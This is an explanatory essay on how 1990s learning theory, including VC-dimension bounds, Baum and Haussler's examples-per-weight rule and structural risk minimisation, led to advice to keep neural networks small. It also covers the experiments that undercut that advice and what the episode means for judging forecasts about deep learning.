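# How learning theory misjudged large neural networks, and what that means for AI forecasts

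## What learning theory says about network size and generalisation

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central problem is to find conditions under which a program that does well on the examples it learned from will also do well on new ones.

A neural network is one such program. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a digit from 0 to 9, through layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a toy network with three inputs, two middle layers of four and six units, and a single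 output. That network has 53 parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

Around 1990, researchers took some theorems of learning theory as a reason to keep neural networks small, and some of them expected large networks to disappear. But large networks became the basis of modern artificial intelligence. The episode matters today because people are again using theoretical arguments to predict what deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, will never do. Judging the old or new predictions requires knowing what kind of statement the theorems are.

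### Why a good fit to the training data proves little

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, starts with a newcomer to an island who wants to tell from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. The newcomer tastes some papayas and notes the results. These are the training examples, and a prediction rule's training error is the share of them it gets wrong. The newcomer cares about the rule's true error, which is the probability that it misjudges a papaya picked at random from the same island.

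A rule's training error can be far from its error on new papayas. Suppose a rule stores every papaya in the sample, repeats the stored answer if exactly the same colour and softness turn up again, and otherwise answers "not tasty". Its training error is zero on any sample. But if half the island's papayas are tasty, and colour and softness vary so finely that no two fruits match, the rule misjudges half of all new papayas, which is no better than tossing a coin. A polynomial can represent this rule, contrived as it looks, so a learner that searches among polynomials for a perfect fit may end up with something equally useless.

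A rule overfits when it fits accidents of the training data in a way that makes it perform worse on new data. Good performance on new examples from the same source is called generalisation.

The practical remedy is to hold some examples back and test the finished rule on them. The error on this test set is an unbiased estimate of the true error, because those examples were not used in training. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That number does not depend on the size of the network. However, a test set can only be used after training, and learning theorists wanted a guarantee in advance.

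### Uniform convergence

The arithmetic that works for a test set fails for the training set, because training uses those examples to choose the rule. Suppose a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. Someone who picks the person with the best record and expects them to keep getting heads is mistaking luck for skill. Similarly, a training method that searches a large class of functions for the lowest training error may pick one that fits the examples by chance.

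Uniform convergence removes the risk. A class of functions has this property if, given enough examples, training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. It then makes no difference which function training selects. For a class of N functions Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a sufficient number of examples m:

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two errors, and δ is the acceptable chance of drawing a misleading sample. With both at 5%, a single function requires 738 examples, and a class of a million functions requires 3,501. The number of examples grows less than fivefold because N enters the formula only through its logarithm.

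A network with p parameters, each stored in 64 bits, can take at most 2^(64p) different forms. The logarithm of that number is proportional to p, so even this crude count gives a guarantee that requires a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters.

### Capacity and the VC dimension

Counting functions is crude because many functions behave alike on any data one could collect. Theorists therefore prefer to measure capacity, which is the richness of the set of functions a model can represent, regardless of which one training finds. The standard measure in the 1990s was the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory behind it around 1970. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

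For example, a straight line in the plane can classify points by giving one label to everything on one side and the other label to everything on the other. Three points that do not lie on one line have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A line can produce any of the eight, because it can keep all three points on the same side or separate any one of them from the other two, with the labels either way round.

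This is no longer possible with four points. If they form the corners of a quadrilateral and each pair of opposite corners has its own label, no line can separate the two pairs, because the diagonals cross. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three and has a different label from them, no line can separate it from them. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

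A line in the plane has three parameters in the usual formula, two for direction and one for position, and its VC dimension is also three. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a counterexample in which a family of sine waves has frequency as its only parameter. Its VC dimension is infinite, because a wave of high enough frequency can fit any labelling of any number of suitably chosen points. For networks, the parameter count is a fair guide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a proof that a network of on/off units with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most about p log p, a kind of bound that Eric Baum and David Haussler had applied to networks at the end of the 1980s. For the units most common today, the VC dimension also grows roughly in proportion to p if the number of layers stays fixed.

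### The generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a theorem under which, with high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most a stated amount. In the version that Berner and colleagues give for classifiers, it reads:

true error ≤ training error + c × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures capacity, m is the number of training examples, and c is a fixed constant. The added term grows like the square root of d/m, so halving it requires four times as many examples or about a quarter of the capacity.

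The bound holds only "with high probability" because a random training set may be unrepresentative. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, a newcomer who tries three of them still has a 2.7% chance of finding all three bad, and no method can learn much from that sample. The number δ is the maximum probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. At δ = 1%, the bound holds for at least 99 out of 100 training sets that one might draw. Lowering δ to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 4.6 to 13.8, which hardly matters when d is in the thousands.

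"For every distribution" means that the bound holds with the same constant whatever the source of the examples. The bound assumes only that training examples and new examples come independently from the same source, so applying it requires no knowledge of papayas, images or speech.

A theorem that covers all sources must cover those where the labels are pure coin tosses and every rule has a true error of 50%. A network with enough capacity to reproduce any labels on its training set will still reach zero training error on these sources, so the theorem cannot guarantee it a gap of less than 50 percentage points. Theorists call such a theorem a worst-case result because it covers every possible distribution, including ones that never occur in practice. Covering every function in the class also weakens the guarantee. As *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) points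 out, a fixed class of large networks contains some that memorise noise. A uniform bound has to hold for those as well as for the network that training produces.

The formula could easily be mistaken for advice on model size. A small class of functions may contain no good rule, so even its best member makes many errors, while a large class probably contains a good rule but increases the second term of the bound. Textbooks described a U-shaped curve in which test error falls as the model grows and then rises again, with the best size somewhere in the middle. Experimenters later found a second fall after the rise, which they named double descent.

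### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

The generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be much lower. Suppose a network with a VC dimension of 1,000,000 is trained on 10,000 images until its training error is zero. If c is 1 and we ignore δ, the added term is the square root of 100, which is 10, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1,000%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. If a test on fresh images then finds an error of 2%, that result is consistent with the bound. Doubling the VC dimension would raise the bound to about 1,414%, while the measured error might fall to 1.5%, and the theorem would still be true.

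Real cases give similar results. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does the calculation for a network with 45 million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The permitted gap is about 30, or 3,000%. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note that just 72 units in the first layer are enough to make bounds of this type vacuous on MNIST. They obtained bounds of 16% to 22% on a two-class version of the task, using a different method that takes the trained weights into account and applies to a randomised version of the network. The error on held-out examples was around 3%. Even an informative upper bound can therefore be five or more times the measured error, which is too high to serve as a prediction.

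A lower bound, by contrast, shows that the error in some case is at least a certain size. The best-known example is the no-free-lunch theorem. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learning method that sees fewer than half of all possible inputs, there is a source of data on which some function makes no errors, but the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of a true error of 12.5% or more. The proof uses the fact that the labels of unseen inputs could be anything, so for each method one can choose labels that contradict its guesses. The same argument shows that m examples are too few to safely learn any class of functions that can label 2m points in every possible way.

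The proof constructs the bad source to defeat one particular method, and another method would succeed on it. We therefore can't conclude anything about photographs or speech unless they resemble that source.

Lower bounds show that the classical upper bound is tight in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The number of examples that suffices for every source and the number needed for the hardest source both grow like d/ε², or closer to d/ε if some function in the class makes no errors. Sharper algebra therefore could not have made the classical bound useful for large networks. In *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, van Erven (2026) writes that theory requires far more examples than parameters, whereas far fewer are enough in practice. That gap must come from the data people actually have or the functions that training actually finds, which the worst case leaves out.

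A third kind of statement is an estimate of roughly how large the error will be. A test set provides one for a particular network and a particular source of data. The actual error can be higher or lower than the estimate. Anyone deciding whether to build a larger network would want an estimate of this kind.

### Theorems and forecasts

A theorem's conclusion holds in any year for any network that meets its assumptions, whereas a forecast specifies an outcome and a date and can be scored when that date comes.

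An American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, described in Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Entrants gave probabilities, and the organisers scored them by the squared distance from what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event occurs and 1.28 if it does not. The scores are most informative over many questions. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner in the Wall Street Journal (2015), recalls a market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down a health care law. When the court upheld the law, a journalist called the forecast wrong, although the market had given that outcome a 25%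 chance.

Vague forecasts cannot be scored. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, require that a clairvoyant be able to say definitively how a question turns out. Many older predictions fail this test, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* when trying to check forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. One of Muehlhauser's examples, from 1983, was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000. The forecast gives no threshold for "large" or "significant".

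"Large networks generalise badly" has the same defect. A version that could be scored might be "by the end of 2000, no network with more parameters than training examples will get below 5% error on a named set of handwritten digits". Neither theorem implies this forecast. The generalisation bound typically permits any error from 0% to 100% for such a network, and the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a data source built to defeat the learner. The forecast also requires assuming that handwritten digits are close to the worst case, or that training tends to settle on the bad functions in the class, and only experiments could support either assumption.

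## 1988 to 1995: from capacity bounds to the advice to keep networks small

By the late 1980s researchers were training networks to turn text into speech sounds, predict the local structure of proteins and play backgammon. They chose a network's size by educated guess and then ran backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the training error. Only some of the trained networks did well on new examples. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) asked how large a network one should try to fit to m training examples.

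### What Baum and Haussler proved

Baum and Haussler studied networks of threshold units. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. Let N be the number of units and W the number of weights, counting each threshold as a weight.

To find an upper bound on the VC dimension of such a network, they counted the labellings it can produce. A single unit with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1, so a line in the plane, which is a unit with two inputs, has a VC dimension of 3. By a theorem that Norbert Sauer published in 1972, a class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways when m exceeds d, where e is about 2.718. Lines can therefore produce at most about 744,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points.

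The units can be ordered so that each takes its inputs only from the data or from earlier units. The first unit can respond to the m points in a limited number of ways. Each of those responses fixes the inputs to the second unit, which again has a limited number of possible responses, and so on to the last. Multiplying these numbers together gives at most (eNm/W)^W labellings for the whole network.

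A VC dimension of m requires all 2^m labellings of some set of m points. As m grows, 2^m eventually outruns the product, and it has already done so at m = 2W log₂(eN). Therefore:

VC dimension ≤ 2W log₂(eN)

For a network with 100,000 weights and 1,000 units, the limit is about 2.3 million, or 23 per weight.

The second result gives a number of examples that is enough for good generalisation. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to tolerate on new data. Baum and Haussler's Corollary 4 requires

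m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

If someone can then find weights, by any method, that classify at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples correctly, the network will almost certainly classify at least 1 − ε of new examples correctly. For a network with 100,000 weights and 1,000 units, and a tolerated error of 10%, the formula requires about 406 million training examples, and the network must classify at least 95% of them correctly.

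The third result is a lower bound on the number of examples needed, and it covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. Baum and Haussler showed that the VC dimension of such a network is at least roughly W. They combined this with a general lower bound from earlier work and concluded that about W/(32ε) examples are needed in the worst case. Any learning algorithm that uses fewer has, on some distributions, at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε, even though some setting of the weights makes no errors at all. In the example, this threshold is about 31,000 examples.

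The proof shows this only for some distributions. Their inputs can be ordinary, since a one-hidden-layer network can produce every labelling of almost any set of about W points, but their labels can be anything, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Baum and Haussler called such distributions "reasonable". That may be true of the inputs, but the labels of handwritten digits are not arbitrary, because they depend on the shapes of the digits.

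### The examples-per-weight rule

The two sample sizes, 31,000 and 406 million, differ by a factor of about 13,000, which is too wide a range to plan a project on. Baum and Haussler therefore dropped the constants and the logarithm and suggested using about W/ε examples. At 10% error, this means ten examples per weight, or about a million for the network with 100,000 weights.

They acknowledged that this followed only loosely. They wrote that one "might guess" the figure of ten, and credited the rule of thumb to Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer, adding that it "appears to work fairly well in practice". They said that the constant 32 was undoubtedly too high, that they had not seriously tried to reduce it, and that they did not know whether the logarithm was necessary. Multiplying 32 by the logarithm, 12.7, gives 406, which is the whole difference between the rule and Corollary 4. In their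 conclusion, they expected the true constants to be nearer to 1 and thought the logarithm might be unnecessary for the distributions and architectures seen in practice.

So the rule rested on Widrow's experience and on a proof that was consistent with it. The proof was also consistent with a rule 32 times more lenient, and with far fewer examples being enough for some types of data.

The theorems also covered networks of on/off units, while the networks people trained had units whose output changes smoothly. Backpropagation needs smooth units because it depends on gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error, which cannot be used with on/off units. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, explained this to Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*. Baum and Haussler conjectured that similar bounds would hold for smooth units. They described the case of several hidden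 layers as largely open, apart from their upper bound.

Under this rule, a larger network needed more examples. Most people had a fixed data set, however, so the rule limited the size of their networks. With 10,000 examples and an acceptable error of 5%, it allowed about 500 weights. Connecting ten output units directly to an image of 10 by 10 pixels already takes 1,010 weights, including biases.

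Baum and Haussler saw one way around the cap. People often chose a large network because they did not know in advance how complicated the right rule would be. They could still start with a large network if they used a training method that sets as many weights as possible to zero. A further corollary shows that the required sample then depends mainly on the number of weights that remain, and only logarithmically on the original size. If a network starts with 100,000 connections and ends with 10,000 weights and 1,000 units, the formula gives about 77 million examples. If the designer had known from the start which 10,000 weights to keep, the figure would have been about 41 million. Not knowing therefore less than doubles the number of examples needed, and both figures are far below 406 million. Baum and Haussler concluded that minimising the number of non-zero weights "may be a fruitful approach".

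### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat came to the same worry from statistics. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) they treated a neural network as one more way of fitting a curve to data without assuming the curve's shape. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, and noting its output for one particular input. Leaving aside noise in the answers themselves, which no method can remove, the expected squared error at that input has two parts:

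expected squared error = (average output − right answer)² + variance of the outputs

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A small network gives 7 when trained on half of the possible samples and 9 when trained on the other half. Its average is 8, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1 and the expected error is 5. A large network gives 6 or 14 equally often. Its average is exactly right, but its variance is 16, so its expected error is also 16. In practice one has only one training sample, and on any one sample the large network is further from the right answer.

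In experiments with handwritten digits, Geman and colleagues found that bias fell and variance rose as they added hidden units. More data reduces variance, so a flexible network can work well if the training set is large enough. The dilemma in their title was that hard problems seemed to require unattainably large training sets. They concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning, whatever hardware they ran on. They thought the real challenge was representation, meaning what the designer builds in before learning begins. In their view, a statistical method couldn't be expected to discover for itself what makes an object the same object under different lighting, textures and viewpoints. They considered digits a special case because the shapes were few and simple and the training sets were very large.

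The formula is an identity that holds for any method of prediction, but it does not imply that variance must keep rising as a network grows. That claim came from experiments with the network sizes and training methods of the time, and the pessimism about perception came from a judgement about how much data anyone would ever have.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik, whose work with Chervonenkis was the basis for Baum and Haussler's bounds, turned the theory into a procedure. He had done that work in the Soviet Union, and according to the Franklin Institute's *Vladimir Vapnik*, its importance went largely unrecognised until he made a long visit to the United States in 1989. In 1991 he moved there permanently to join AT&T Bell Laboratories.

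The usual way to train a network is to look for the weights with the lowest training error. Vapnik argued in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that this is sound when the number of examples is large compared with the VC dimension. With fewer examples, even a training error of zero does not guarantee a low error on new ones. He proposed minimising the sum of the training error and the term the generalisation bound adds to it. He called this sum the guaranteed risk and the method structural risk minimisation.

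To apply it, one arranges the available functions in nested sets, each containing the one before, so that the VC dimension h rises from set to set. One finds the function with the lowest training error in each set, adds the term for that set, and keeps the function with the lowest total. With ℓ examples and a permitted failure probability of η, Vapnik's added term is

√((h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ)

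Here is an invented case with 10,000 examples and η at 5%:

| VC dimension | Training error | Added term | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 9% | 39% |
| 100 | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 64% |

The procedure selects the middle row, but it compares guarantees, and Vapnik knew the bound was loose. He noted that the worst decision rule in the set probably determines the bound, and that the bound is accurate for error rates near 50% but not for small ones, which are "the case of interest". He offered a tighter version for small error rates.

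For neural networks, he gave three ways to build the nested sets. The first is to increase the number of hidden units step by step. The second is weight decay, which practitioners already used. It limits the total size of the weights by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the training error. The third is to smooth the inputs by varying amounts before the network receives them. The second and third methods reduce capacity without reducing the number of weights.

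His evidence came from digits in a US Postal database, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. People misread about 2.5% of these digits. A five-layer network trained in the ordinary way to minimise training error misread 5.1%. With the same architecture, a method that included a form of weight decay reduced the error to 4.1%, and one that smoothed the inputs reduced it to 3.95%. The best result, 3.3%, came from local estimation, which fits a separate simple rule to the training examples near each new input.

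On a test set of that size, 5.1% is about 102 mistakes and 3.3% is about 66, so the overall gain is substantial. The difference between weight decay and smoothing is only about three mistakes and could easily be luck. Vapnik took the results as evidence that large gains require new principles rather than small changes to algorithms. The results do suggest that controlling capacity helped, but they lend little support to the idea that networks should have fewer weights, because Vapnik reported no values of the bound for these networks and two of the three improvements left the architecture unchanged.

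### The support vector machine

The same Bell Labs group produced a classifier built around capacity control, which became known as the support vector machine (SVM). Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces its beginnings to Paris in 1989, where she compared neural networks with kernel methods, older techniques that classify a new example by its similarity to stored ones. She dates the invention to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement an algorithm of Vapnik's and the group combined it with what is now called the kernel trick.

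Many lines may separate two groups of points in a plane. An SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest point on either side. Those nearest points are the support vectors, and deleting all the other training examples would not change the line.

The margin links this to structural risk minimisation. If all the data lie within a distance R of a centre, and one allows only boundaries with a margin of at least γ, the VC dimension is at most about R²/γ² + 1. With R at 1 and γ at 0.1 that is 101, whether the data have three dimensions or three million. Demanding a wider margin therefore moves the learner to a smaller set in the nested sequence. (Strictly, one has to fix the sets before looking at the data, whereas the margin depends on the data. Theorists repaired this part of the argument later in the 1990s.)

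Because the bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, an SVM can use a great many of them. A straight boundary is often too simple for raw pixels, but it may be enough if the inputs also include products of pixels. An image of 100 pixels has 4,421,275 different products of four pixels, too many to compute for every image. The kernel trick avoids computing them, because finding the widest margin requires only a measure of similarity between pairs of images. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and raising the sum to the fourth power gives the same number as multiplying their suitably scaled lists of 4.4 million products entry by entry and adding up the results.

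Such a machine has, in effect, one weight for each of the 4.4 million products, and people trained SVMs of this kind on a few thousand examples. Under the examples-per-weight rule, this should have failed. SVMs followed Vapnik's theory more faithfully than any other method, yet they broke the rule of thumb that others had drawn from it. Vapnik fully approved, because his concern was capacity, and limiting the number of weights was only one way to limit it.

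SVMs also required less expertise to use than neural networks. Their training problem has a single best value, which standard methods can find, whereas two training runs of a neural network may reach different solutions. LeCun told Mitchell that he found the theory "very cute" but regarded the method as a tangent, because an SVM does not learn its own representation of the data. Whoever chooses the kernel fixes the features in advance, and training only determines how to combine them.

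### From theory to advice

By the early 1990s, researchers had several methods for making networks smaller or less flexible. The simplest was to use fewer hidden units. They chose the number by training networks of several sizes, testing each on held-out examples, and keeping the size with the lowest error.

Pruning starts from a large network and deletes the weights that seem to matter least, usually with more training afterwards. In 1990 LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla of Bell Labs published a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage, which used the curvature of the training error to estimate how much the error would rise if a given weight were set to zero.

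Weight elimination does something similar during training. It adds a penalty for each weight, but the penalty levels off as the weight grows, so training pushes small weights towards zero and mostly leaves large ones alone. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, shrinks the largest weights most.

The advice reached a wide public through *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 1997), a guide that Warren Sarle posted every month to an internet discussion group on neural networks. The 2001 version says that a network with at least 30 training cases per weight is unlikely to overfit much, and that 5 per weight may be enough if the data are free of noise. A network with 100,000 weights would therefore need 3 million examples, or 500,000 if the data are noise-free. Sarle left out the tolerated error rate, which was part of Baum and Haussler's rule. By their formula, 30 examples per weight corresponds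 to an error of 3.3%, and 5 to an error of 20%.

Sarle qualified his numerical advice. He named plentiful data as the best protection against overfitting, and warned that a network with too few weights will miss real patterns. He described the trade-off of Geman and colleagues as "not really a dilemma". He explained that the size of the weights matters as well as their number, and mentioned Peter Bartlett's 1997 theorem relating generalisation error to weight size. One of his general conditions was stricter, in that a learner must work with a restricted class of functions and cannot use a method that can fit every imaginable one.

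His figure of 30, like the number in Corollary 4, is a sufficient amount of data, so a network trained on fewer examples won't necessarily fail. Baum and Haussler's lower bound does describe failure, but only for some distributions, and at a sample size 32 times smaller than their rule of thumb. The theorem, the rule and the FAQ therefore don't support the conclusion that a network with more weights than examples is bound to overfit.

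None of these researchers predicted that people would give up large networks. Baum and Haussler guessed about sample sizes. Geman and colleagues came closest to predicting failure, but they wrote about "current-generation" networks and gave no date. Vapnik used a neural network as his main example of how to apply the theory, and Sarle was helping people get networks to work. Few researchers seem to have predicted outright failure in print, and the clearest dated prediction of it comes from a private bet.

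### The Jackel–Vapnik bet

Larry Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, which included LeCun and Vapnik. The group had built the SVM and some of the best digit-reading networks of the time. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995), by LeCun, Jackel, Guyon, Vapnik and seven colleagues, compared methods of digit recognition. Jackel and Vapnik made two bets that same year and put them in writing.

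In the first bet, Jackel wagered that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets. Understanding meant having a theory with stated conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added a clause that he would also win if he worked out the theory himself.

In the second, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind. Jackel bet that somebody would.

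Vapnik won the first wager because no such theory existed in 2000. Bartlett's theorem was a step towards one, but even the bounds that Dziugaite and Roy obtained in 2017 applied only to randomised networks.

Jackel won the second bet. The losing prediction was that nobody would be using neural networks, so a single user would have been enough to prove it wrong. LeCun told Mitchell that he took up neural networks again in 2002 and became a professor at New York University the next year, with computer vision as his main application. Businesses also kept using neural networks, for instance to detect credit card fraud.

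Vapnik would probably have won a milder bet that most machine learning researchers would be using something other than neural networks in 2005. By LeCun's account, everyone in the machine learning community had lost interest in neural networks by 1998, and they had become a "topic of mockery". LeCun had left the subject around 1996 to work on compressing scanned documents. But by 2012, the result of that milder bet would have looked like a poor guide to the future of the technology.

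Both men accepted that big networks work well on large data sets, and their first wager was about whether anyone would explain why, so Vapnik was not betting that large networks would overfit. The terms don't include his reason for the second wager. He may have thought that a method with a theory would beat one without, and by 1995 he had a method with a theory to offer.

KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes a discussion twenty years later in which Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's impressive performance on practical problems but still had reservations about the method. He complained that deep learning and big data both had the flavour of brute force. He suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and said that in his experience the devil always appeared as brute force.

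## 1989 to 2012: evidence against the advice, and why networks still lost ground

Evidence against the advice to keep networks small had been published well before Jackel and Vapnik made their bets. It came from modest experiments, most of which showed only that extra weights did little harm. Hardly anyone could yet point to a large network that did something no other method could.

### Tests on handwriting and artificial tasks

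In 1989, *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* reported an early direct test by Martin and Pittman, who developed handwriting software at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. They trained networks on digits from bank cheques and on capital letters that people had written with a stylus. For the digits, their smallest network with one hidden layer had 50 hidden units and 18,560 weights, and their largest had 383 hidden units and 142,103 weights.

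Martin and Pittman found that smaller networks generalised no better than larger ones, even when examples were scarce. If capacity decided how well a network generalises, the smaller networks should have done better, at least in that case. With the largest training sets, the best networks misread 4% of new digits and 5% of new letters. A person who read the same digit images got 3.4% wrong.

Under the rule of ten examples per weight, the largest network would have needed about 1.4 million examples to reach an error of 10%. Martin and Pittman found that about 5,000 were enough, or one example for every 28 weights.

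This result does not contradict Baum and Haussler's theorems. Their lower bound for a network of this size is about 44,000 examples, but it applies only to the hardest distributions, and handwritten characters are evidently not among them. Martin and Pittman thought so too, and doubted that worst-case analysis was very relevant to natural recognition tasks. They also suggested that gradient descent reaches only a tiny fraction of the functions a network can represent, in which case the size of the whole set would matter little.

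They saw weaknesses in their own evidence. They usually stopped training at a training error of 2–3%, which may have prevented overfitting, although they saw none when they trained for longer on large training sets. They also suspected that the number of connections was a poor measure of capacity. Making groups of units share weights cut the number of weights in the digit network from 62,210 to 4,857 but improved performance only slightly, mainly with small training sets. They advised developers to spend money on collecting examples before spending it on tuning the network.

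David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro asked how far the average error lies below the theoretical limit. If a network classifies all m of its training examples correctly, the VC bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. Some earlier results suggested that the actual error might shrink exponentially. A network with a 16% error rate after 100 examples would need 1,600 examples in total to reach 1% under the 1/m law, but only 500 if every further 100 examples halved the error.

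Cohn and Tesauro's 1990 paper *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* compared pairs of artificial tasks. In one pair, the first task was to decide whether more than half of 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, were 1. The second was to decide whether 50 inputs, each taking any value between 0 and 1, added up to more than 25. A single unit can solve either task, and its VC dimension is 51 in both cases. Cohn and Tesauro trained twenty networks at each of 24 training-set sizes and tested every network on 2,048 new examples.

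The error fell exponentially with the 0-or-1 inputs, but with the continuous inputs it followed the 1/m law and stayed within a small constant factor of the theoretical limit. The results differed in the same way on a harder pair of tasks, in which an extra input could reverse the answer, though less clearly for the 0-or-1 version. Two tasks with the same VC dimension can therefore differ greatly in how quickly a network learns them.

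Half of this evidence favoured the theorists. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) wrote that the worst-case bounds might be more relevant to average performance than people had realised. Nobody had a good explanation for the other half, in which networks learned fast. Some physicists' theories predicted exponential learning if there was a gap between perfect networks and the next best ones, but Cohn and Tesauro found no sign of such a gap. Their networks also had fewer than 100 weights and usually more examples than weights, so the experiments show little about oversized networks.

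### Networks with more weights than examples

By the mid-1990s few people trusted any exact ratio of examples to weights, according to Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi's *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996). But most still believed that a network should have fewer weights than training examples. To test this belief on a task for which they knew the right network size, Lawrence and colleagues built a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights, and recorded its outputs for random inputs. They then trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to reproduce those outputs. A student with 10 hidden units, and so 221 weights, could in principle copy the teacher perfectly.

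The larger students did better on average. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, reported that students with 30 hidden units did best when trained on 200 examples, and students with 40 did best when trained on 2,000 or 20,000. A student with 30 hidden units has 661 weights, more than three for each of the 200 examples. But with so few examples, students of every size did poorly.

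The larger students did better because they were easier to train. Every student could have reached a training error of zero, but none did, and the larger ones came closer on average. Extra units probably give gradient descent more ways around flat regions and dead ends. Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage to disappear if someone trained the 10-unit students perfectly, and they still favored finding the smallest network that works.

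Lawrence and colleagues saw the same pattern with real data. They trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or about 364 per photograph. The largest made the fewest errors on new photographs, even without any method to prevent overfitting. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference. The test set also had only 50 photographs, so each mistake changed the error rate by two percentage points.

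A smaller demonstration shows why intuition about overfitting, which many people had learned from polynomials, was a poor guide to networks. Lawrence and colleagues took 21 points from a smooth wave and added some noise. A polynomial of order 10 fitted them well, but one of order 20, which has as many coefficients as there are points, followed the training points closely and swung wildly between them. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, seven times the number of points, produced a reasonably smooth curve. Excess weights were often harmless, but not always. With only six points, a network with three hidden units overfitted, and Lawrence and colleagues also cite experiments by Müller and others in which networks of up to 256 weights overfitted strongly when examples were few.

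The broadest of these studies, *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000) by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, began from the "conventional wisdom" that networks with too many hidden units generalise poorly. Some users had noticed otherwise once they could train large networks on real problems. The earliest such report that Caruana and colleagues knew of was the 1991 journal version of Martin and Pittman's work.

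Caruana and colleagues chose seven problems. Two were parity tasks, in which the network must decide whether the number of 1s in a string of 7 or 12 bits is odd. The others were NETtalk, which turns text into speech sounds, controlling a robot arm, steering a car from camera images, and two tasks of modelling sonar readings from a robot that wandered a university's corridors. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that the networks could overfit. Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, which gave it about 500 to 100,000 weights.

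For a network with 100,000 weights and a tolerated error of 10%, the examples-per-weight rule requires a million examples. Caruana and colleagues had at most a thousandth of that. Conversely, 1,000 examples would have allowed a network of 100 weights, so even their smallest networks were about five times too large. (The comparison is rough, because some of the tasks had continuous outputs, for which there is no simple error rate.)

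On four of the seven problems, the largest networks did no worse than smaller ones. They did worse on the two sonar tasks and the driving task, but the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Making a network slightly too small hurt performance more than making it far too large.

These results depended on early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out examples is lowest. Without it, networks of any size could overfit, and on NETtalk even small ones overfitted considerably. The training method also mattered. On a small curve-fitting problem, Caruana and colleagues replaced ordinary backpropagation with conjugate gradient, a faster method that reached a lower training error. The networks then overfitted much more, and their size made more difference. A bound that depends only on the class of functions cannot account for this difference, because both methods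 searched the same class.

### Attempts to explain the missing overfitting

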